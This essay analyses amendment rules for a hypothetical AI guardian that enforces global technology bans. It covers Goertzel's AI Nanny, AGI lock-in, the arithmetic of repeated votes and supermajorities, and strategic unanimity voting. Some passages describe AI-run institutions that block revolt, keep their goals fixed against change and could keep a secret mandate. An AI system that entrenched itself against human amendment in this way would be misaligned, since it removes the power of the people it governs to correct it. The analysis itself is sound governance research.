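# Amendment procedures for the mandate of an AI guardian that limits technology

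## What an AI guardian's mandate is and why its amendment rule matters

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI system able to stop anyone, anywhere in the world, from building certain technologies. Its mandate is the list of things it must prevent, along with the definitions and thresholds that determine what falls on the list. Its amendment rule is the procedure by which people can change the mandate. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether to build a guardian, but they have written very little about how people should amend its mandate afterwards. Most of the useful evidence comes from human institutions with a similar problem (constitutions, treaties, voting bodies, regulators of risky biology), so applying it to a guardian is always an inference.

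### The AI Nanny proposal

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched an early version of such a system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His Nanny would be an AI somewhat smarter than people, connected to surveillance systems across the world and in control of a very large force of robots. Its designers would set its goals in advance, including a strong inhibition against modifying those goals, a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its other work, and a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. He wanted the Nanny to allow time for research on how to safely reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*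 (2012), also allowed for a Nanny that would put off the Singularity forever.

The case for an AI guardian rests on a trend that Goertzel thought likely, though not certain. As technology advances, smaller groups with less money and less skill can do more damage, and governments get worse at spotting them in time. He expected voluntary restraint to help little, because if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. The result would be a period, possibly a very long one, in which any of a great many actors could cause a catastrophe. A system that can stop all of them would end that period. Goertzel did not much like the idea. He compared it to government, which he saw as odious but necessary, and one of his premises was that very long constraints on new technology are undesirable.

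### One ban, and the words for changing it

A hypothetical mandate might have a single entry, which bans anyone from building a machine that makes complete working copies of itself out of material it gathers from its surroundings. The ban applies if at least 90 per cent of each copy's mass comes from such material. Someone might want this ban because such machines could multiply quickly. If every machine makes one copy a day, a single machine becomes more than a billion within thirty days.

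An amendment loosens the mandate if it permits something the mandate forbade, and tightens it if it forbids something the mandate permitted. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would loosen this ban, as would exempting machines whose copies stop copying after ten generations. Cutting the threshold to 50 per cent would tighten it.

When people vote on such a change, they may not know whether the machines are dangerous. Loosening the ban when the machines are in fact catastrophic is a wrongful release, and keeping it when they are safe enough to use is a wrongful retention. Both terms depend on the facts about the technology, not on how well people deliberated, so a careful vote on the best available evidence can still produce either error. A mistaken tightening also counts as wrongful retention from the day it takes effect until somebody reverses it. The two errors differ greatly in how much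 harm they do, and much of the design of an amendment rule depends on that difference.

The definitions matter as much as the prohibition, because whoever interprets them can loosen or tighten the ban without changing its text. They might have to decide, for example, whether a bacterium engineered to secrete plastic is a machine, or whether a robot factory that receives ore by lorry has gathered it from its surroundings.

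### Why a guardian's rules could outlast any human ones

Human institutions seldom keep a rule intact for centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could keep one for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One of their examples of a goal such an institution could preserve is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

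A written law survives, but most of what its drafters had in mind does not, and later readers have to guess how they would have handled a case they never imagined. An AI could spend a long time going over edge cases with the drafters, and the institution could then store exact digital copies of the whole AI. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted at some point, independently of the others, and the institution goes by the majority. With three copies the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in many distant places protects against a fire or an earthquake, which could damage all the copies in one building at once, so their failures would not be independent.

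William MacAskill restates the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and explains how it affects interpretation. The institution keeps the original AI and reloads it to check later versions whenever they have learned a great deal and might have drifted. He likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. In the running example, the institution would answer the question about the lorry as the drafters' AI would have on the first day, however much the world had changed since.

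Regimes also change course when leaders die, and democracies change as one generation replaces another. AI systems need not age, so an institution that runs on them need not face succession. It is unclear how much this matters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, estimating that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most of the added durability of AI-run institutions must come from something other than the absence of aging.

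The most likely source is the absence of successful revolt. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or police joined an uprising or stood aside while it happened. An institution whose soldiers, police and power-station staff are all loyal AI systems does not depend on anyone who might change sides. Outsiders could not easily assemble a force to beat it either, because it could afford to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or somewhat greater, cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022. They expected the price to fall, so even one AI watcher for every person would take only a small part of a rich economy's output. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

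This is an untested argument about feasibility. The paper calls its claims about storage and resisting disruption solid. It expresses less confidence that anyone can build AI systems that hold the intended goals and keep them while learning, and notes that work on this problem has so far produced many arguments that it could be very hard. Asking what a good amendment rule looks like means assuming that someone has solved this problem and that the guardian faithfully carries out whatever the rule decides. The paper also leaves open whether people would want such permanence, and suggests that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could not later change.

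The argument applies unusually well to a guardian that limits technology. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society will stay stable if it stagnates, because new inventions have been one of the main causes of changed values. They mention the printing press and the spread of Protestantism as an example. A guardian that holds back inventions would also, to some degree, hold back the changes of mind that might lead people to revise its mandate, though this is an inference from their account.

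A short initial term does not remove the problem either. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for twenty more, and then uses those to gain another forty. When asked what should happen if the 200 years ran out with the hard problems unsolved, Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more.

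### The other ways that rules change

A bad human law can lose its effect without anyone repealing it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that officials today detect and punish only some offences because their time and attention are limited. Some laws fall out of use through neglect, and people evade others. Judges and officials also read awkward rules narrowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over institutions that no longer need them, treats this kind of discretion as one of the things that tie states to human interests. It adds that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that populations have kept revolution as a last resort.

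Kolt worries about what he calls perfect enforcement, in which AI systems discover and penalise even the smallest offence. This would make civil disobedience very hard. It might also make lawful reform very hard, since people who challenge a law could face punishment before a court heard them.

A guardian would go further than perfect enforcement, under which a person can still break the law and take the penalty. A penalty is no use once self-copying machines are loose, so the guardian has to stop anyone from building the first one. This is closer to Pre-Emptopolis, the imaginary city in Seth Lazar's *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), whose rulers have made non-compliance impossible by design. Lazar argues that ordinary law has two virtues almost by accident: it has to be public, or people could not obey it, and people can always disobey it if they accept the consequences.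 Pre-emptive rule doesn't have to be public or leave room for disobedience, and it can be wholly invisible.

The lock-in argument implies that none of these routes would be open under a guardian. The guardian would not neglect its duties, and nobody would evade it for long. The original AI would be available to stop any drift in interpretation. There would be no human police force to refuse an order, and revolt would fail. If the ban on self-copying machines was a mistake, the amendment rule would be the only way to correct it, short of a malfunction. None of the works above states this conclusion about a guardian's mandate, but it follows if their premises hold.

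Some of the lawbreaking that a guardian would eliminate deserves to disappear. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects to romantic views of lawbreaking because most of it is self-interested fraud, theft, bribery and evasion that shifts burdens onto other people. A guardian exists to close the gaps that would let someone release a catastrophic technology, and it can't do that while leaving them open for conscientious lawbreakers. If a protester could build a self-copying machine in public, someone who intended to release one could build it too.

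Disobedience and evasion weaken a rule, but they also produce evidence about whether it is needed. If hobbyists had run forbidden machines for thirty years without an accident, voters would have some reason to doubt the ban. An effective guardian prevents such violations, so whoever amends its mandate has to get that evidence some other way.

Much of ordinary politics could continue under an AI guardian. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let the population change it by voting. They describe institutions that are stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, and think it plausibly good to leave open a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They also doubt that such an institution would need to suppress ideas. People could publish and march against the guardian's ban, but their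 protests would lift it only if they persuaded those who decide under the amendment rule. To make that case, they would need to know what the ban is. A guardian could work with a secret mandate, so its designers would have to deliberately require that it be published.

### What an amendment rule consists of

Goertzel touched on this problem but mostly left it unaddressed. He imagined a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch and nobody could undo the mistake. He replied only "Oops." Another critic asked what would happen if researchers learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, with 180 still to run. Goertzel recommended patience, which could mean 180 years of wrongful retention by design. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, the delay could last for a set time, until set conditions are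 met, or forever, and the people living under the Nanny have no say in any of these cases.

Two of the goals that Goertzel gave the Nanny slightly resemble an amendment rule. One is to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals. That helps with a misreading, but not with a goal that the designers understood perfectly and got wrong. The other is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humanity would oppose if they knew in advance. On a generous reading, this would lift the ban on self-copying machines once enough people objected to it. But the Nanny would estimate what people would think rather than holding a vote, Goertzel leaves the threshold vague, and a sudden surge of enthusiasm could change the rule overnight. He also does not settle which goal takes priority when this one conflicts with the duty to prevent dangerous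 technologies.

What is missing becomes clearer from the choices that any amendment rule has to make, openly or not:

1. Who may propose a change. If only governments can, a ban that suits every government never comes to a vote, however many people want the machines.
2. Who decides. It might be states with one vote each, all adults, a panel of specialists, or two separately counted groups that must both agree.
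3. What share must approve. Any required share above one half is a supermajority.
4. How long people must wait, either between the proposal and the vote or between the vote and the change.
5. In what steps the change arrives. One vote could free the machines everywhere at once, or could allow ten of them on one island for five years.
6. The default, meaning what happens to the ban if a review ends without a decision.

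These choices affect one another. A high threshold does little good if the deciding body is a dozen people who all trust the same adviser, and a long delay protects nobody if the proposer can start it years before anyone is paying attention. An amendment rule must also specify whether it applies to itself and whether some bans are exempt from amendment.

The default, meaning the outcome if a vote falls short, is easy to overlook and can matter more than the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters want to lift the ban on self-copying machines and 40 per cent want to keep it. Under a rule that keeps the ban unless two thirds vote to lift it, the ban stays. If the ban instead expires on a fixed date unless two thirds vote to renew it, the same voters would let it expire, because only 40 per cent support renewal. Whenever support for lifting the ban is between one third and two thirds, neither side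 can reach its threshold, so the outcome is the default the drafters chose.

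## The two ways an amendment can go wrong, and what repeated votes do to the odds

The default the drafters choose determines whether a deadlock risks wrongful retention or wrongful release. How strongly an amendment rule should favor retention or release depends on how much harm each error would do and how many times people will vote.

### When loosening a ban is worth the risk

Suppose people must decide once and for all whether to lift the ban on self-copying machines. Compared with keeping the ban, lifting it gains B if the machines are safe and loses L if they are catastrophic, with B and L measured in the same unit. Let q be the probability that the machines are catastrophic. The expected gain is then (1 − q)B and the expected loss is qL, so the gain is larger only if q is below B/(B + L).

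This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B. If the two are equal, people should lift the ban whenever the danger is below one half. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if L is 9 times B, to 1 per cent if L is 99 times B, and to about one in a million if L is a million times B. Two voters who agree about the evidence can therefore vote differently if one thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than going without the machines and the other thinks a million times worse.

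L can be smaller than B. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compared launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a safe launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years of life. Launching then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. In the notation above, B is 1,360 years per person and L is 40, which gives the same figure.

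Few entries in a guardian's mandate would have a threshold that high, because it depends almost entirely on abolishing ageing. In Bostrom's more modest case, where a safe launch adds only 20 years of life, the threshold falls to one third. If self-copying machines lengthened the average life by one year, the same formula would give a threshold of about 2.4 per cent.

The answer also varies between voters. If the gain is 20 years, someone with ten years left could accept a 67 per cent risk, while someone with sixty left could accept only 25 per cent. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. More evidence about the machines would not settle this kind of disagreement.

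### What waiting is worth

If people vote to keep the ban this year, they can usually still lift it later, but if they lift it and self-copying machines get loose, they may be unable to reverse that. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while information is still arriving "option value" or "quasi-option value". The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

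The effect can be large. Suppose that lifting the ban gains 1 if the machines are safe and loses 50 if they are catastrophic, and that the probability of danger is 1 per cent. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so lifting the ban looks worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.49. Now suppose that research will settle the question within ten years, and that waiting loses a tenth of the benefit. People who wait will gain 0.9 if the machines are safe and will keep the ban if they aren't, for an expected gain of 0.89. Waiting is much better, even though the probability of danger was below the threshold. Lifting the ban at once would make sense only if that probability were below about 0.2 per cent, because acting early gains only the tenth of the benefit that waiting would lose.

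If the research will reveal nothing, lifting the ban now becomes better than waiting, which gives only nine tenths of 0.49. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if people cannot learn more in the meantime.

If a guardian's ban is effective, it cuts off some of the evidence about the banned technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's original result concerned information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by doing, where people find out what a technology does by scaling it up. In their model the two kinds of learning need not be substitutes, since some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. They find that a regulator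 who wants the best worst-case result should cap how fast the technology can grow and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. A total ban is a cap of zero, which leaves only learning by waiting, so the ban's option value depends on whether people can learn enough from simulations, theory and work on permitted components.

How much is lost by waiting depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live and calculated that delaying the settlement of nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives per second, even on his most conservative assumptions. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. For a utilitarian who counts all those lives, he argued, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.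 If the future lasts a billion years, waiting a century loses one ten-millionth of it, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million.

In the same paper Bostrom made an exception for people who care mainly about those already alive. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that many people will die of old age during the wait. He takes up this view in his 2026 paper, so it does not contradict the earlier one. About 170,000 people die every day, and on this view each of those deaths counts against delay.

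Bostrom's simplest timing model, in which safety research steadily reduces the risk, gives very different launch dates depending on the starting risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent, about eight months for 20 per cent, and zero for 5 per cent. In the first two cases, the launch would go ahead with about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Bostrom does not offer these results as policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

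Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the risk of launching AGI against the risk of another catastrophe during the wait, and found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. A working guardian would make waiting less risky by preventing other catastrophes, but it would not reduce deaths from ageing unless its mandate allowed the medicine that prevents them.

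An amendment rule can't be neutral between these views. Someone persuaded by the 2003 argument would hardly mind if lifting a mistaken ban took three centuries, but someone who counts only the living might consider that delay nearly as bad as never lifting it.

### What repeated votes do to the odds

A failed proposal can be put to a vote again. Suppose the machines are in fact catastrophic, and each vote has a probability p of wrongly releasing them. The chance that n votes in a row all keep the ban is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of a wrongful release by then is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of a wrongful release within a century is 63 per cent if there is a vote every year and about 10 per cent if there is one every ten years.

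Repeated votes also help correct the mistake of keeping a ban that should be lifted. If the machines are safe and each vote has a 30 per cent chance of lifting the ban, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will be lifted within ten votes. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a global vote on a dangerous technology would go wrong.

| Votes held | Chance of having released a catastrophic technology (1 per cent per vote) | Chance of having released a safe technology (30 per cent per vote) |
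|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 5% | 83% |
| 10 | 10% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Almost all the benefit of voting again comes in the first ten votes, while the risk keeps growing for hundreds.

A late approval also deserves less trust than an early one, unless something has changed between votes, such as the evidence. Suppose people start with even odds that the machines are catastrophic, and safe machines are thirty times as likely to win approval in any one vote. If the first vote lifts the ban, there is about a 3 per cent chance that this was a mistake. If ten votes fail and the eleventh succeeds, the chance of a mistake is about 52 per cent. The ten failures are strong evidence of danger because safe machines would almost certainly have won approval earlier.

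The economist Li Gan (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each leading AI company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1 per cent per month. Gan shows that a monthly risk of 1 per cent adds up to about 11 per cent over a year and 70 per cent over ten years. Limiting the risk in each period does not limit the total risk unless the number of periods is also limited, and the same is true of votes.

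If p never changes and people can vote forever, a wrongful release is eventually certain, however small p is. The total risk stays below certainty only if the error probabilities shrink from vote to vote, fast enough that they add up to a finite sum. Suppose the chance of error at the k-th vote is 0.01/k², or 1 per cent at the first vote, 0.25 per cent at the second and 0.11 per cent at the third. Even over endless votes these add up to less than 1.7 per cent, so the chance of ever making the mistake is below 1.7 per cent too.

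If the chance of error at the kth vote is 0.01/k instead, the sum of the chances is infinite and a mistake is again certain eventually, but the risk after a million votes is still only about 13 per cent. A designer who wants a rule to last ten thousand years rather than forever could reasonably accept that.

But whatever makes wrongful releases rarer may also make correct ones rarer. If the chance of releasing a safe technology falls in the same way, from 30 per cent at the first vote to 7.5 per cent at the second and so on, there is a 57 per cent chance that people will never release it.

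If a catastrophic technology always has at least, say, a thirtieth of a safe one's chance of approval, any schedule of votes that is certain to lift every mistaken ban eventually is also certain to release the catastrophic technology eventually. To guarantee the first without the second, voters must keep getting better at telling the two kinds of technology apart. Requiring a larger majority each time would not necessarily help them do that, but new evidence might. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic of infinite series, not from observing any real voting body.

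An amendment rule therefore needs limits on resubmission. Requiring a demanding majority does not determine how much risk people are taking if a failed proposal can return the next day. The rule must also define what counts as the same proposal. Otherwise, if voters refuse to raise the threshold for self-copying machines from 90 to 99 per cent, supporters could come back with 98 per cent, or with the same proposal plus a trivial exemption.

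A separate limit on each ban may not be enough either. If the mandate forbids twenty technologies, all catastrophic, and people vote on each once a decade with an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful release in a century is 87 per cent.

This arithmetic assumes that the votes are independent, but real votes would share voters, advisers and arguments. Suppose half of all possible electorates never make this mistake and the other half make it 2 per cent of the time, so that the average error rate is still 1 per cent. The risk of at least one error in 100 votes is then 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the votes were independent. Dependence can also raise the risk, for example if campaigners learn from each defeat which arguments work.

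The arithmetic also assumes that the danger never changes. If someone works out after 80 years how to reliably stop runaway machines, lifting the ban in year 81 is no longer an error. A safe technology could become dangerous too, for instance if people came to depend on something it would destroy.

### A ban that nobody can lift

Option value is a reason to keep a ban only while people can still lift it, because a permanent ban on a safe technology is irreversible too. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover what they spend on emissions cuts or to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. The economist Charles Sims adds that political inflexibility can make an environmental policy hard to reverse, which favours weaker protection than people would otherwise choose. He says this effect is often larger than that of irreversible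 environmental damage. That ranking probably doesn't hold for a technology that could kill everyone, but the irreversibility of a ban should still be counted alongside the irreversibility of the harm it prevents.

Permanently banning some technologies could cause an enormous loss, even on the view that delay hardly matters. In 2003, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If people could never settle other star systems without self-copying machines, a permanent ban on safe ones could meet the second part of that definition. His argument for patience supports waiting a million years to release the machines safely, but it does not support never releasing them.

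A temporary ban can become permanent without anybody choosing that. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that a pause on AI could become a de facto "permaban" because the people in charge keep postponing its end, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding "not today". This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. If the people deciding are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, each generation can have good reasons to leave the decision to the next. Bostrom thinks competition between several actors would probably break the pattern, and worries more about a single dominant actor or a coordinated international body. A world with a guardian would be an extreme case, since nobody could go ahead alone.

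A fixed cap on the number of votes would deliberately create the same problem. It would also remove the option value of waiting at the last permitted vote, because nobody could act on anything learned afterwards. In the earlier example, voters who expected decisive evidence within ten years should have lifted the ban only if the danger was below 0.2 per cent. If they knew they would never vote again, the threshold would return to 2 per cent. A cap meant to prevent wrongful release would thus give voters a good reason to accept ten times as much danger at the final vote. Spacing votes further apart, or requiring new evidence before a failed proposal can return, would reduce the number of votes without making any of them the last.

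## Global supermajorities

Spacing votes apart gives people fewer chances to release a catastrophic technology. A supermajority requirement is meant to make a mistake less likely at each vote. But a rule like "two thirds of the world must agree" doesn't specify who counts as the world, and the right fraction depends heavily on how many voters decided independently.

### Counting states, people or both

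The United Nations has 193 member states. If each has one vote and lifting the ban on self-copying machines requires the votes of two thirds of them, 129 states can lift the ban and 65 can keep it in place. On recent UN population estimates, the 129 smallest members have less than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the 65 smallest have about 1 per cent. India has about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan's share of their country's vote is roughly 145,000 times an Indian's.

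Counting votes by person instead of by country shifts power to a few large countries. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's population. India and China alone have about 35 per cent, enough to defeat any proposal under a two-thirds rule if everyone in both countries voted against it. Such unanimity would not normally happen in a free vote, but a government that controls the news or the counting of ballots could deliver its whole population's votes as a bloc.

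A double majority requires approval from two groups counted separately, such as states and people. This prevents small states from lifting the ban against the wishes of most people, or a few large countries from lifting it against the wishes of most states. But anyone who could block a proposal under either count can still block it, so a double majority makes it less likely that the ban will be wrongly lifted and more likely that it will be wrongly kept. The Council of the European Union usually needs the approval of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population, and it limits this problem by requiring at least four states to form a blocking minority.

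Even in a single country, a small group can block an amendment. Three quarters of the American states must ratify an amendment to the US Constitution, so thirteen states can stop one. Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2 per cent of the population could prevent an amendment, and he thought amendment should be hard, "but not that hard", according to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*.

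### The two conditions in the superintelligence statement

One prominent proposal to ban a technology includes conditions for lifting the ban. In October 2025 a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

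Lifting the ban would require the agreement of both scientists and the public. The proposal defines neither condition and doesn't say who would lift the ban once both were met, so it is incomplete as an amendment rule. The British peer Lord Hunt endorsed both conditions in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* but did not explain how to measure them.

Measuring scientific consensus requires deciding who counts as a scientist, what share of them makes a consensus, and what to ask them. The choice of question can change the result greatly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about two nearly identical outcomes. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. Many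 of the best-informed researchers also work for companies that would profit from lifting a ban, but excluding them would lose much of the expertise.

A referendum, an opinion poll or a vote by representatives could establish public approval. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. That polling measured support for imposing a ban, so people would have to be asked again about lifting it. The requirement for "strong public buy-in" also needs a numerical threshold, since 64 per cent would satisfy a three-fifths requirement but not a two-thirds one.

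Requiring approval from both scientists and the public suits a decision that involves two kinds of judgment. Scientists can better estimate how likely the machines are to be catastrophic, while the public can say how much it values the benefits and fears the loss. But most people learn about the danger from scientists, so if the scientists are wrong, the public will probably make the same mistake.

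### How large a margin independent voters need

Suppose all voters want the same thing and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Suppose also that each votes the right way with probability q, independently of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if q is above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With q = 0.6, the majority in a group of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is wrong less than one time in a billion.

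A simple majority rule treats lifting a ban on catastrophic machines and keeping a ban on safe ones as equally bad errors, but for a guardian they usually aren't. Suppose Y people vote to lift the ban and N vote to keep it. If the machines are safe, each yes vote had probability q and each no vote had probability 1 − q. If they are catastrophic, these probabilities swap. Each yes vote therefore multiplies the odds that the machines are safe by q/(1 − q), and each no vote divides them by the same number. A yes and a no cancel out, so the votes' effect on the odds depends only on the surplus Y − N.

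Before anyone votes, there are some prior odds of danger. Multiply these by L/B, the loss from a catastrophe divided by the gain from safe machines, and call the result R. Lifting the ban has a positive expected value if the evidence from the votes outweighs R, which happens when

Y − N > ln R / ln(q/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.6, each surplus yes vote multiplies the odds of safety by 1.5. If R is one million, the right-hand side is about 34.1, so a surplus of 35 yes votes is enough, whatever the size of the electorate. In a vote of 1,000,001 people, a result of 500,018 to 499,983 would be enough. Raising R to a trillion increases the required surplus only to 69. If voters were right just 51 per cent of the time, an R of one million would still require a surplus of only 346.

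It would be reckless to lift a ban because of a nearly even vote, since such a vote would be strong evidence that the assumptions were wrong. If a million people were each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the vote would be very close to 600,000 against 400,000, in one direction or the other. A nearly even split would be about 200 standard deviations from either result.

This formula, a simple derivation for voters of equal ability, belongs to an established line of work. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in how well they judge, such as the three department heads of a firm. If they judge independently, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that person's odds of being right, as *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous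 Choice Situations* explains. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would get about 5.4 times the weight of someone right 60 per cent of the time. A later paper, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, identifies when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert's judgment, or a qualified majority (one with a threshold above half).

If billions of people voted independently, they would not need a two-thirds rule to guard against ordinary mistakes. The case for a large supermajority must rest on correlated error, in which many voters are wrong for the same reason, or on unequal interests.

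### Shared mistakes

Suppose the world's voters belong to blocs of equal size. Everyone in a bloc follows the same adviser, and each adviser is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If R is still one million, the required surplus is now 35 blocs, because a million people repeating one adviser's opinion provide only one piece of evidence.

| Independent blocs | Blocs that must vote to lift the ban | Share of the vote |
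|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 518 | 52% |
| 193 | 114 | 59% |
| 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 50 | 43 | 86% |
| 35 | 35 | 100% |
| 34 or fewer | No result is enough | None |

A two-thirds rule is therefore roughly right for a hundred independent blocs, too strict for a thousand and much too lax for fifty. Nobody knows how many independent opinions the world would have about self-copying machines. There might be only a few if most governments relied on the same laboratory, or if most voters asked the same AI system for advice.

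Some mistakes could mislead every bloc at once. Suppose all the advisers rely on a single simulation. If the machines are catastrophic, there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulation will fail to show this and everyone will vote yes. Even a unanimous vote can then raise the odds of safety by at most a factor of 100, far short of the factor of a million needed. No voting threshold can fix this, but adding independent tests can. Three tests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of missing the danger, could provide just enough evidence if safe machines always passed.

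### Unequal interests

The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on L and B, but Bostrom's figures showed that old people can reasonably accept a bigger gamble on a life-extending technology than young people can. Under simple majority rule, an older majority could impose its preferred gamble on younger people. A supermajority requirement makes this harder, but it also gives more power to a minority that profits from the ban, such as mining companies that self-copying machines would put out of business.

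Unequal interests cause another difficulty when there are more than two options. Suppose people can keep the ban, allow the machines on one island, or allow them everywhere. A third of voters rank the options in that order. Another third like the island best and the ban least, and the rest like "everywhere" best and the island least. The ban then beats the island by two to one, the island beats "everywhere" by two to one, and "everywhere" beats the ban by two to one. Under simple majority rule, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

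Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found conditions under which a 64 per cent requirement prevents such cycles. They treated proposals as points in a space with one dimension per issue. They assumed that voters prefer proposals closer to their own ideal, and that these ideals spread out around a centre without gathering in separate camps (formally, that their density is concave). No rival can then win more than 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d of the vote against the average of these ideals, where d is the number of issues. This limit is 50 per cent for one issue and 56 per cent for two, and never exceeds about 63.2 per cent.

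The three groups in the island example do not meet these conditions because they are separate camps. Each option beats another with 67 per cent of the vote, so the options would still cycle under a 64 per cent rule. The theorem also does not ensure safety, since a proposal that no rival can beat might still permit a catastrophic technology.

### Unanimity and the lone veto

A unanimity rule can protect poorly against wrongful release when voters think strategically, even though it lets a single well-informed objector block a release. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this by modelling a jury that must agree unanimously to convict. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to releasing a catastrophic technology, because each is a wrong decision that requires everyone to vote yes.

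A delegate whose own evidence suggests that the machines are dangerous affects the outcome only if every other delegate votes yes. But if they all vote yes, they have probably seen evidence of safety that together outweighs hers, so she has a reason to vote yes as well. The other delegates can reason in the same way, so their yes votes are weaker evidence than they look. In the model's equilibrium, delegates with worrying evidence sometimes vote yes, and they do so more often in larger groups.

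Suppose release requires a unanimous vote, danger and safety are equally likely, each delegate's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and delegates consider both errors equally bad. In the model, as the group grows, the wrongful release rate approaches 23 per cent and the wrongful retention rate approaches 47 per cent. If twelve delegates each voted according to their own evidence, the wrongful release rate would be less than one in a million. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, both error rates approach zero as the group grows.

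Delegates deciding about a possible catastrophe would probably be more cautious. If they want to be 99 per cent sure that the machines are safe, the same equations give a wrongful release rate below one in 10,000, but about 98 per cent of safe technologies stay banned. For a guardian, strategic voting under unanimity would therefore mostly cause wrongful retention, although the paper is best known for warning about wrongful release.

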